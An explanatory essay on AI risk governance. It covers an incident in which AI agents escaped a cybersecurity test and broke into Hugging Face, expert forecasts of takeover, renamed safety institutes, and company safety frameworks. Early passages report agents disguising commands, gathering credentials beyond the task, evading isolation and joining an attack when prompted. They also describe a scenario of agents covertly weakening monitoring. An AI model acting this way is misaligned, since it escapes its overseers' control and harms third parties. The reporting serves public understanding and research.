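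Ajeya Cotra took part in an independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), she writes that 1,200 agents communicated and 700 of them worked on the attack. About 7% of the records she and her colleagues examined contained commands that an agent had disguised as something else.

Some agents refused to join in, including one that called the activity on the board "clearly unethical" and left. A different agent reasoned that its task did not permit harm to real systems, but went ahead when another posted "GO".

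*Concrete Problems* would class this as an accident and a case of reward hacking, though the systems involved were far more capable than its cleaning robot. The harm would rank low on the engineers' severity scale, since nobody was hurt and OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data. People took it seriously because it made something worse seem more likely.

The incident bears on some steps of the argument for loss of control and hardly at all on others. As instrumental convergence predicts, the agents collected passwords and access without being asked, sometimes because these might be useful to the group. They also got past the isolation that OpenAI had relied on. However, they showed little sign of wanting to survive. Cotra saw several agents volunteer for risky experiments on the group's behalf and end their own runs early. The agents also did not face OpenAI's full defences. OpenAI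 had left off the safeguards it gives its public products, and it later found that the usual product set-up could make such break-ins more than 100 times less likely. Monitoring that it already used elsewhere would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

None of this shows whether an AI system could resist a determined effort to shut it down, let alone whether it could kill everyone. Even so, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" about loss of control. It paused part of its training and later rewrote the framework it uses to judge dangerous capabilities.

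Cotra goes further: compared with the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier, the incident felt to her "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expects that within six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. They could then draw in newer models and weaken the monitoring while the company hands them more of its work, until governments and armies depend on them too. People can soon check her six-month forecast, but the "50%" is harder to interpret because nobody knows how far the earlier cheating was from a takeover.

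Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, disagrees with this account. In the institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she blames OpenAI for "sidelining very basic engineering practices" and argues that talk of autonomous machines lets the company escape responsibility while making its products look powerful. A Lawfare article makes a similar point using the historian Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype", meaning criticism that doubles as advertising because the critics accept the industry's grandest claims. The article does not suggest that OpenAI staged the breach.

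Khlaaf is right about the engineering, and OpenAI's own account of the missed warnings supports her. Raji and Dobbe had found the same pattern in the Uber and Tesla crashes. But Khlaaf's explanation is not very reassuring. If one of the world's richest AI companies skipped basic precautions with its most capable model, it is harder to argue that people would simply contain a dangerous system. And when an agent breaks into another company's servers, the break-in is real whether or not the agent intended anything.

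### What experts expect now

The latest large expert survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, closing a month before the break-in. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios: slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work.

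| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Sudden extinction would count as such a catastrophe, so a consistent forecaster can't give it a higher probability than these figures. A takeover that left most people alive would not count. The experts thought smaller disasters were much more likely. They gave a median probability of 62% that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050.

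In the best-known survey that does ask about extinction, from 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers for the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median of 1,321 answers was 5%, and that a minority with very high estimates pulled the mean up to 16.2%. The audience at the public event, a discussion at Harvard, gave a mean of 50.5%, which illustrates how much the result depends on who attends.

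Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* complained that being preoccupied with speculative futures distracts from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the 5% figure by noting that four differently worded questions produced similar medians.

A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most. Only 3% put existential risk first, the team reports in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* This is compatible with the earlier finding, because a researcher can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry more about disinformation, which she sees every day.

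Several prominent researchers gave much higher estimates in late 2026. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Hubinger put the risk at more than 10% within ten years and said Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. But he considers the risk from current models low, according to Maxwell's *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (2026).

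Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November by saying that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems "call the shots" and people who want to stop them are as helpless as a private citizen facing the US military (Wells 2026, in *Driverless*). He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die. He puts the three-year risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. A week later, speaking as a private citizen, he said on a podcast that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%.

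Those numbers are consistent only if the danger grows or the industry slows down. A steady risk of 10% a year comes to 27% over three years (1 − 0.9³), while a 50% risk over three years requires about 21% a year. Christiano says that much of the risk lies further in the future, and that racing ahead without precautions would push the one-year figure well above 10%.

His warning carries some extra weight because he changed his mind. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he had long believed AI would advance fairly gradually and that people could make it safe. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that Hinton, who spoke at the same lectures, said that superintelligence is closer than people had expected and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Hinton's earlier estimate of the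 probability of doom as 10–20%, and Yampolskiy's as 99.9%.

LeCun's estimate is effectively zero. Most other sceptics decline to give a number. Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that governments should not base policy on such probabilities, because there are no past extinctions by AI to count and no tested theory from which to calculate the odds. Their argument is an equally good reason to distrust Christiano's even odds and LeCun's zero.

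## Government safety institutes and their change of name

In November 2023, five months after the statement on extinction, the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. That month Britain and the United States each founded an AI Safety Institute to test the most advanced models. Both institutes had dropped "safety" from their names by the end of 2026.

### Three categories at Bletchley

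*AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's introduction to the event, says that AI safety has no agreed definition and suggests "the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI". These harms can be deliberate or accidental, can affect one person or the whole world, and can be physical, psychological or economic. Critics of such broad definitions later complained that people were stretching safety to cover every value.

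The summit's agenda was much narrower than the definition. It focused on misuse and loss of control. The government left misinformation, discrimination and mass automation to other forums, such as the OECD, and to each country's domestic policy.

The discussion paper for the summit, the UK government's *Frontier AI*, covers all three categories. It lists unreliable information, disrupted labour markets and bias as societal harms, and biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation campaigns as forms of misuse. It also describes two ways to lose control of AI. People may hand important decisions to AI systems and find it too difficult to take them back, or the systems may act to increase their own influence. The paper calls the second possibility controversial and concludes that the systems of 2023 were not capable enough to pose a significant risk of it. Paul Christiano and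 Arvind Narayanan, who disagree about how seriously to take a machine takeover, both commented on the paper.

The categories overlap because some depend on what caused the harm and others on who suffers it. If a chatbot invents a cure that turns out to be poison, the paper classes this as a societal harm, although the victim is one person with a physical injury. If someone uses the chatbot to spread the same false cure on purpose, the paper classes it as misuse, although the injury is the same. The paper also notes that discrimination can count as an alignment problem, since the system is doing something its developers did not intend, which is also one of the ways the paper expects people to lose control.

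Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union then agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. It calls fairness, privacy and bias mitigation "critically important", but it links "particular safety risks" to frontier models, the most capable ones, and expresses special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. Delegates also discussed the spread of AI through society, which *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists as one of four subjects discussed at the summit.

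### From Safety Institute to Security Institute

The British institute began with a wider remit than the summit. Its launch statement, the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, said the institute would explore every risk, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the "most unlikely but extreme" one, humanity losing control of AI completely. This is close to the engineers' approach, which puts all risks on one scale of severity and likelihood.

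The founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), names four areas for early tests:

- capabilities that could help malicious people, including in cybercrime, chemistry, biology and large-scale disinformation
- effects on society, including psychological impacts, privacy harms, biased outputs, discrimination and damage to democracy
- the strength of the safeguards that stop people from misusing a model
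- abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving human operators or making copies of itself

Unlike the FAA, the institute was to measure the risk of AI systems and leave others to decide how much to tolerate. It would not declare any system "safe" or take responsibility for decisions to release one.

On 14 February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference, the technology secretary Peter Kyle renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, emphasises chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and announces a new team to study criminal misuse. The institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Yet in the same release Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that its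 focus had been on security from the start.

Kyle gave several reasons for the change over the following days. In *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) argued that the new name better described what the team had always done, and that the country could not enjoy the economic benefits of AI without dealing with its risks. Other programmes in his department would handle bias. One of them, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, funds ways of reducing discrimination. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) added that the change matched what the public expected of such a body, but he gave no evidence for this. He also pointed to 18 months of growth in the AI capabilities most relevant to national security.

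The claim that nothing changed is hard to reconcile with the AI Safety Institute's founding document, which lists bias among the institute's first subjects. It fits the institute's published results better. The institute's early description of its methods still named societal impacts as one of three key risk areas. However, its May 2024 report on five language models covered chemistry and biology, hacking, autonomous agents and safeguards, but not bias, so much of what Kyle dropped had only been promised.

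The announcement calls the remaining subjects "the most serious risks", but it does little to rank them by severity. A single fraud would rank low on the engineers' scale, while a biased lending model could turn away thousands of people, and neither Kyle nor the press release compares the two. The division is more likely political. Few people dispute that fraud, abuse images and nerve agents are harmful, whereas "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination", as Kyle put it, draws a government institute into an argument. That division isn't clear-cut either, because discrimination in hiring and lending is already unlawful in Britain.

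UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes a critic who was "deeply concerned" about the removal of bias from the institute's remit and warned that a range of harms to people and society could go unaddressed. Kyle answered that other teams would address them. That would meet the objection only if those teams could test frontier models as closely as the institute does, and a fund for reducing discrimination may not be equipped to do that.

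### Safety and security

Engineers usually use "safety" to mean protection from accidents and "security" to mean protection from people who intend harm. The difference affects risk estimates. A warehouse gate that fails at random one time in twenty still prevents 95% of the deaths. If an intruder learns how to disable it, the gate fails whenever the intruder wants it to, and records of past failures are little help in predicting how often that will be.

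"Security" has at least two meanings when applied to AI. One is the security of the AI system, which people can attack by stealing the model or by hiding instructions in the text it reads. The other is national security, which someone can threaten by asking a chatbot for help with a nerve agent, without attacking the chatbot itself. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* describes safety as the broader term, which also covers misinformation from chatbots and the effects of AI on society.

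Loss of control fits badly under "security", because it can happen without anyone intending it. Kyle still included it, by counting AI models among the possible attackers. Citing the International AI Safety Report, he told Parliament that risks might come not only from malicious people but "from the models themselves".

The break-in at Hugging Face was both a security breach, for Hugging Face, and an accident, for OpenAI. An institute that studied only malicious people would have missed the cause, and one that studied only accidents might have paid too little attention to how the agents got in.

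### What the British institute did next

Neither the old mission statement nor the new one contains the word "safety" or "security". The AI Safety Institute's *About us* gives the mission as minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The AI Security Institute's *About us* describes giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks and developing ways to reduce them. The AI Security Institute names seven examples of its research areas, three of which (alignment, control and autonomy) are about AI systems that do not behave as people intend.

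| Subject | Founding document, 2023 | Renaming, 2025 | Research areas listed later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Included | Kept | Cyber misuse, safeguards |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Not named | Added | Not named |
| Loss of control | Included | Kept in Kyle's statement, absent from the press release | Alignment, control, autonomy |
| Persuasion | Included | Not named | Human influence |
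| Psychological effects | Included | Not named | Not named |
| Bias and discrimination | Included | Dropped | Not named |

The later list gives only examples, so an omission from it proves little. It omits chemical and biological weapons, which the institute still tests for. It also omits psychological effects, but in December 2025 the institute published a survey in which about a third of British adults said they had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year. In July 2025, five months after the renaming, the institute launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, one of the topics in AI safety furthest from ordinary police or intelligence work.

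TechRadar's "pivot to cybersecurity" was therefore a poor prediction. The AI Security Institute still does most of what its founders described, and bias is the only subject the government clearly removed. The institute has since moved closer to the centre of government and is now listed as part of the Cabinet Office.

### The American institute

The US institute opened inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, with about $10 million a year. Its original duties included standards for authenticating AI-generated content. In March 2025, before the institute's name changed, *Wired* reported that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the terms it sent to the institute's outside research partners, and had asked them for work on reducing "ideological bias".

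In June the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* gives a very different reason from Kyle's. Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", but he also told the center to keep AI systems secure to national security standards. The center would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also compare American systems with those of adversaries, look for backdoors in foreign ones, and oppose "burdensome" regulation by other governments.

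"Demonstrable" refers to the evidence for a risk rather than its severity, so it favours risks that can be shown in a laboratory today over those that depend on future systems. The statement does not mention loss of control. This omission is the main difference from the British renaming, in which the minister made a point of keeping loss of control.

Observers disagreed about how much the center had changed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for an advocacy group, MacKenzie welcomed the continuation of the center's "core mission under a new name". In *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, Carvao (2025) saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition.

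The center's work gives each of them some support. Voluntary testing continued. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements with the institute in 2024, and Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* reports three more in May 2026. The center also studied how AI agents cheat on tests, which *Concrete Problems* calls reward hacking.

Competition with China became more prominent. In September 2025 the center reported that agents built on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, were on average 12 times more likely than those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted to derail them. It also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as American models did. The second comparison measured political slant and false information, subjects the center had supposedly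 dropped when it changed its name but was now studying in a foreign rival's models.

In late September 2026 President Trump signed an order that made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Some agencies still write "AI" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's page of that name describes its duties almost word for word as in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The page uses the term for any commercial AI product, whereas Yampolskiy had used "superintelligent" for machines that might have to stay locked in sealed hardware.

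Other changes probably matter more than the name. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the center has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader. Without publications, outsiders have little to judge the center by. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and his replacement resigned a few months later. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear this will let politics alter or mute the findings, while others hope it will bring influence and money. The center's budget is still $10 million, about an eighth of the British institute's.

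### The summits and the scientific report

The international AI summits also dropped "safety" from their names. The AI Safety Summit at Bletchley was followed by the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, which added innovation and inclusion to the agenda, the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The next, in Geneva in 2027, is called the AI Summit. In Paris the US vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Britain and the United States declined to sign the closing statement. The British government objected that the statement did not adequately address national security, and three days later Kyle renamed the institute.

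In December 2025 the institutes' international network also dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. But a month earlier, Australia had announced a new body called the AI Safety Institute.

The International AI Safety Report has kept its name, though its contents have changed. The Bletchley countries commissioned it to summarise research on advanced AI, with Yoshua Bengio as chair. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Both editions sort risks into three groups, one of which is "systemic" risks, meaning risks to society at large. This is a broader meaning than the term has in EU law.

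| Group | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content that harms individuals; manipulation of public opinion; cyber offence; biological and chemical attacks | AI-generated content and crime; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks |
| Malfunctions | Reliability; bias; loss of control | Reliability; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour market; global divide in AI research; market concentration; environment; privacy; copyright | Labour market; human autonomy |

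The 2026 edition lists eight risks, down from thirteen. The malicious use category is almost unchanged, but bias, privacy, copyright and the environment no longer have their own sections. The edition presents itself as a study of "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, and other bodies were also studying these four subjects, so the change does not necessarily mean that they were considered less important.

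Although bias was losing its place in the international report, the new edition made room for psychological harm, which is marginal in the engineering tradition of safety. Its section on human autonomy discusses people who rely on AI for their thinking and people who grow attached to AI companions.

Loss of control also changed category. The Bletchley discussion paper had given it a category of its own, but both editions of the report list it as a kind of malfunction, alongside factual errors by chatbots. This is a sensible way to sort harms by cause, but it groups together two harms of very different severity.

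### One word in Chinese

The British institute's change from "Safety" to "Security" might not show in a Chinese translation of its name, because the word *anquan* means both. It appears in the ordinary terms for workplace safety, food safety, cybersecurity and national security. Translators have to choose an English word each time, so readers of the English text may see a distinction that is not in the Chinese original.

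China's national standards committee for cybersecurity published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. It separates risks inherent in the technology, such as flawed models, poisoned data and insecure systems, from risks in how people use it. The second group has four classes:

- cyberspace risks, such as false content, leaked data and automated hacking
- real-world risks, including crime and help with nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons
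- cognitive risks, such as feeds that show people only what they already believe, and propaganda
- ethical risks, which include discrimination, disruption of the social order and AI that escapes human control

China's list puts discrimination and loss of control, which Kyle's distinction separates, in the same class. The second version, from September 2025, expanded the list while the British and international ones were shrinking. It added a group for knock-on effects on society and the environment, including lost jobs and dependence on humanlike chatbots. It also calls for grading risks by where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely they use it, which adds something like severity to the types of risk.

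The word *anquan* is broad enough to cover political speech. The 2024 framework lists threats to "ideological security" among the dangers of AI-generated content, so a chatbot's criticism of the Communist Party can be an *anquan* problem in the same way as its advice on explosives. Two governments can therefore sign a declaration on AI safety, as China and Britain did at Bletchley, and still disagree about whether a model that discusses forbidden politics is unsafe.

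Governments may disagree less about the risk of losing control of AI. The Bletchley Declaration warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and says it could come from unintended problems of control, among other sources. China's framework, which like the declaration is not binding, also lists AI escaping human control as a risk.

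## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and severity as a test

On 18 December 2023, about six weeks after the Bletchley summit, OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, a set of draft rules for tracking "catastrophic" risks and holding back models that pose them. The framework defined a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or severely harm "many individuals" or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The definition included existential risk but was not limited to it.

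"Many" could mean fifty people or fifty million. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is more specific. It covers "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. Even $200 billion, the low end of that range, is 20,000 times the loss that the US military counts as catastrophic.

The definition's financial threshold is harder to meet than its threshold for human harm. If the thresholds are 2,000 deaths and $200 billion, OpenAI is equating one death with $100 million, whereas HSE valued preventing a death at about £1.65 million. By HSE's valuation, a purely financial disaster has to be dozens of times worse than a deadly one to qualify. This matters most for cyberattacks, which usually cause financial losses rather than deaths.

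OpenAI set the severity threshold high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and noted that its other safety work covers many lesser harms. A harm below the threshold can therefore still be a safety problem for OpenAI, but it can't trigger the framework's strongest measure, which is to stop developing a model.

### Five conditions for a place on the list

The 2023 draft tracked four types of risk: cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, persuasion, and "model autonomy", which included a model's ability to copy itself or do AI research without human help. OpenAI described these as the minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. It said it had grouped the risks partly for convenience, and it gave no general test for adding or removing one.

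The 2025 version has such a test. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely if the risk it creates meets five conditions, which it based partly on a similar framework from Meta:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable chain of causes leading from frontier AI to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can find or build tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could reach the thresholds for deaths, injuries or money.
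- Net new: without frontier AI, the same people could not cause the same harm, on the same scale and at the same cost, using tools such as those available in 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or there is no feasible way to remedy it.

None of the conditions concerns likelihood, which is half of the engineers' definition of risk. A risk can be plausible in this sense and still be extremely improbable. OpenAI considers likelihood later, when it judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough, but it gives no figure for how much risk is acceptable.

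The fifth condition excludes many slow harms. Suppose AI puts two million people out of work over ten years and the economy loses $300 billion. The loss is large enough to count as severe, but it arrives gradually, and governments can retrain or compensate people along the way. The risk would probably fail the test, even though it would cost far more than most cyberattacks.

A crime that people already commit can count as "net new" if AI makes it much cheaper or lets far less skilled people commit it. The 2021 baseline also means that small increases in danger add up across models. If OpenAI compared each model only with the previous one, a series of models could each add a little danger without any one of them adding enough to count.

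### Biological weapons, nuclear weapons and self-improvement

Biological weapons meet all five conditions fairly easily. The causal chain is clear enough for experts to divide it into five stages, from the idea for a weapon to its release, and write test questions for each. On severity, OpenAI warns that a new agent as dangerous as those the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention puts in its top class could kill millions. The risk is new if a model helps a novice do what previously required an expert. There may be few ways to stop a contagious disease once it is spreading.

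OpenAI puts biological and chemical weapons in the same category, but it prioritizes biological tests because biological weapons could do more harm. It also uses the biological results as indicators for the whole category.

Nuclear weapons were among the tracked risks in 2023. In 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a second list of "research categories", for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet the five conditions. A nuclear explosion in a city could kill thousands of people, so a lack of severity can't be the reason for the move.

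OpenAI doesn't specify which condition nuclear weapons failed, but its explanation is mostly about measurement. The knowledge needed to build a working bomb is classified, so a company can't fully test whether a model has it. OpenAI also mentions physical obstacles, such as obtaining fissile material, which make it less plausible that someone could build a bomb with a chatbot's help. It still trains its models to refuse dangerous questions about nuclear weapons and plans to consult US national security officials.

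The physical obstacles are a good reason to worry less about nuclear weapons than about biological ones. Secrecy is a weaker reason, because it limits what OpenAI can know about the risk but doesn't reduce the risk. Governments can also run tests that companies can't. Anthropic, for example, has worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration to assess its models.

AI self-improvement, by contrast, got a category of its own in the 2025 version, after the 2023 draft had treated it as one part of model autonomy. It is an unusual item on the list because the capability OpenAI measures, faster research, would cause severe harm only indirectly. OpenAI fears that new capabilities would appear faster than its staff could identify and control the dangers, and that people might eventually lose control of the system.

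Self-improvement is also difficult to measure. One sign of the top level is that AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI's example is a generation that takes four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024. If "several months" means three, the company would have made 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace by the time it confirmed the speed-up. OpenAI therefore added an earlier sign, an AI agent that is better than any human research scientist, although people may disagree about when an agent qualifies.

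OpenAI moved other parts of the old autonomy category to the research list. They include a model's ability to survive, copy itself and resist being shut down, which is close to what many people mean by loss of control. OpenAI judged that its accounts of how these abilities would lead to severe harm were not mature enough. The list also includes undermining safeguards and "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently in safety tests than in real use.

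The severity requirement excludes lesser harms from the framework. How the framework classifies severe risks depends mostly on whether they can be measured and whether there is a well-developed account of their causes. These two criteria separate biological weapons from nuclear ones and self-improvement from self-copying. The requirement that harm be sudden or irremediable excludes slower damage to society. The "net new" requirement excludes little, because an old harm qualifies if AI makes it cheaper to cause.

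OpenAI has a decent reason to require that risks be measurable, because a threshold that nobody can test will not stop the release of any model. But the requirement favours risks that happen to suit a company's tests, much as the US government's focus on "demonstrable risks" does. The research list only partly compensates, because it commits OpenAI to studying the risks on it rather than to holding back a model over them.

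The five conditions also leave room for judgement. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework because it did not meet the conditions, but the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this decision unconvincing.

### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind chose their lists

Other companies set a similar threshold for severity but chose different risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes what the policies share, including thorough testing and conditions for halting development, and adds that each policy takes its own approach.

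Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, three months before OpenAI's draft. The policy's examples of catastrophe were thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, the same scale that OpenAI adopted in 2025. The May 2025 version set formal thresholds for CBRN weapons and for AI that automates AI research, but listed cyberattacks only for further investigation. Version 3, from February 2026, added sabotage by AI systems that organisations rely on and trust with sensitive access. Anthropic's main list therefore includes one form of loss of control, whereas OpenAI had moved the closest equivalents to its research list.

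The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research and models that might undermine human control. It also added harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework. To justify its thresholds, Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then determines the minimum capabilities the model would need.

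Anthropic also reasons from catastrophe scenarios, and neither company has an explicit test for adding a risk to its list, like OpenAI's five conditions. OpenAI's approach makes it easier to see why a risk is missing and to argue with the decision. The companies' lists differ even though they agree on how bad a harm must be, because they disagree about which routes to disaster are realistic and which they can test.

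### What High and Critical set in motion

OpenAI sets two capability thresholds for each tracked category: High, where a model makes an existing route to severe harm significantly easier, and Critical, where it opens a new kind of route. The table paraphrases the thresholds in the 2025 version. A "zero-day" is a software flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.

| Category | High | Critical |
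|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
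| AI self-improvement | Is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research |

At the High level, OpenAI must protect the model from theft during development and have adequate safeguards in place before release. For self-improvement, however, the framework's main table requires only the security controls. At the Critical level, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet specified what safeguards would be good enough for this level, and the rule for all three categories was to "halt further development" until it did.

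OpenAI first runs automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, because an attacker might find a way around the refusals. It treats the results as a lower bound, since people may later find better ways to use the same model.

The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, which decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs closer study, such as a laboratory trial. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group reviews a second report on the safeguards. It then advises the company's leadership, which makes the final decision, overseen by a board committee.

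Under the 2023 draft, OpenAI rated the risk from each model as low, medium, high or critical, before and after adding safeguards. It could release a model only if the rating after safeguards was medium or lower, and continue developing it only if that rating was high or lower. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI rates what a model can do and assesses the safeguards separately, so it can release a model rated critical if it considers the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI dropped the low and medium levels because they had played no practical role.

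The forum review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new structure more sensible but objected that the rules don't specify how confident OpenAI has to be in its safeguards, so they are not "much of a commitment". This criticism is fair, because OpenAI says that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but gives no number comparable to the FAA's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. OpenAI's leaders also judge their own product, unlike the FAA, which judges aircraft built by others.

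OpenAI may also lower its requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows this only if the company confirms that the danger has changed, announces the adjustment, judges that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remains more protective than the competitor. The reasoning is that if criminals can already use an unprotected model, strict limits on OpenAI's model prevent less harm. But the clause makes OpenAI's standard depend partly on its most careless competitor.

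### Astra reaches the Critical threshold

In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, was Critical. It had reached that conclusion the night before. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

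On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating, the first time the company had rated any model Critical. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two zero-days that were not part of the test.

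Experts then tested it on a well-protected browser and operating system. When the browser opened a file Astra had prepared, the attack escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, Astra combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

This is strong evidence that Astra is dangerous when used by skilled attackers, but whether it makes the model Critical depends on the wording of the threshold. The 2023 draft required zero-day attacks "across all software projects", which attacks on a browser and an operating system can't establish. The 2025 version requires them in "many" well-protected critical systems. Under both versions, a model can also qualify by carrying out new kinds of attack from start to finish. OpenAI does not specify which condition Astra met and attributes its decision to the evidence as a whole. Given the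 harm a mistake could cause, choosing the higher rating was reasonable.

The designation was also the first test of the rule about halting development, and OpenAI applied the rule only in part. It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements but allowed other work to continue. On 18 August, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold then and restarted on 28 August, four days before OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical.

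OpenAI can argue that the new controls were the safeguards the rule required, and it made a real sacrifice by delaying its largest run. But *Path to Astra* describes the protections around one model and sets no general standard for Critical models, so outsiders can't check whether the company met one.

Some test results are reassuring. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has further safeguards to catch requests that get through, and at first it planned to give only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities.

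To check for the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave both models very hard hacking tasks and left the surrounding security systems exposed as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in public products, tried to attack those systems in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. If models can tell when someone is testing them, as Christiano warns, Astra's result is weaker evidence of how it would behave outside a test.

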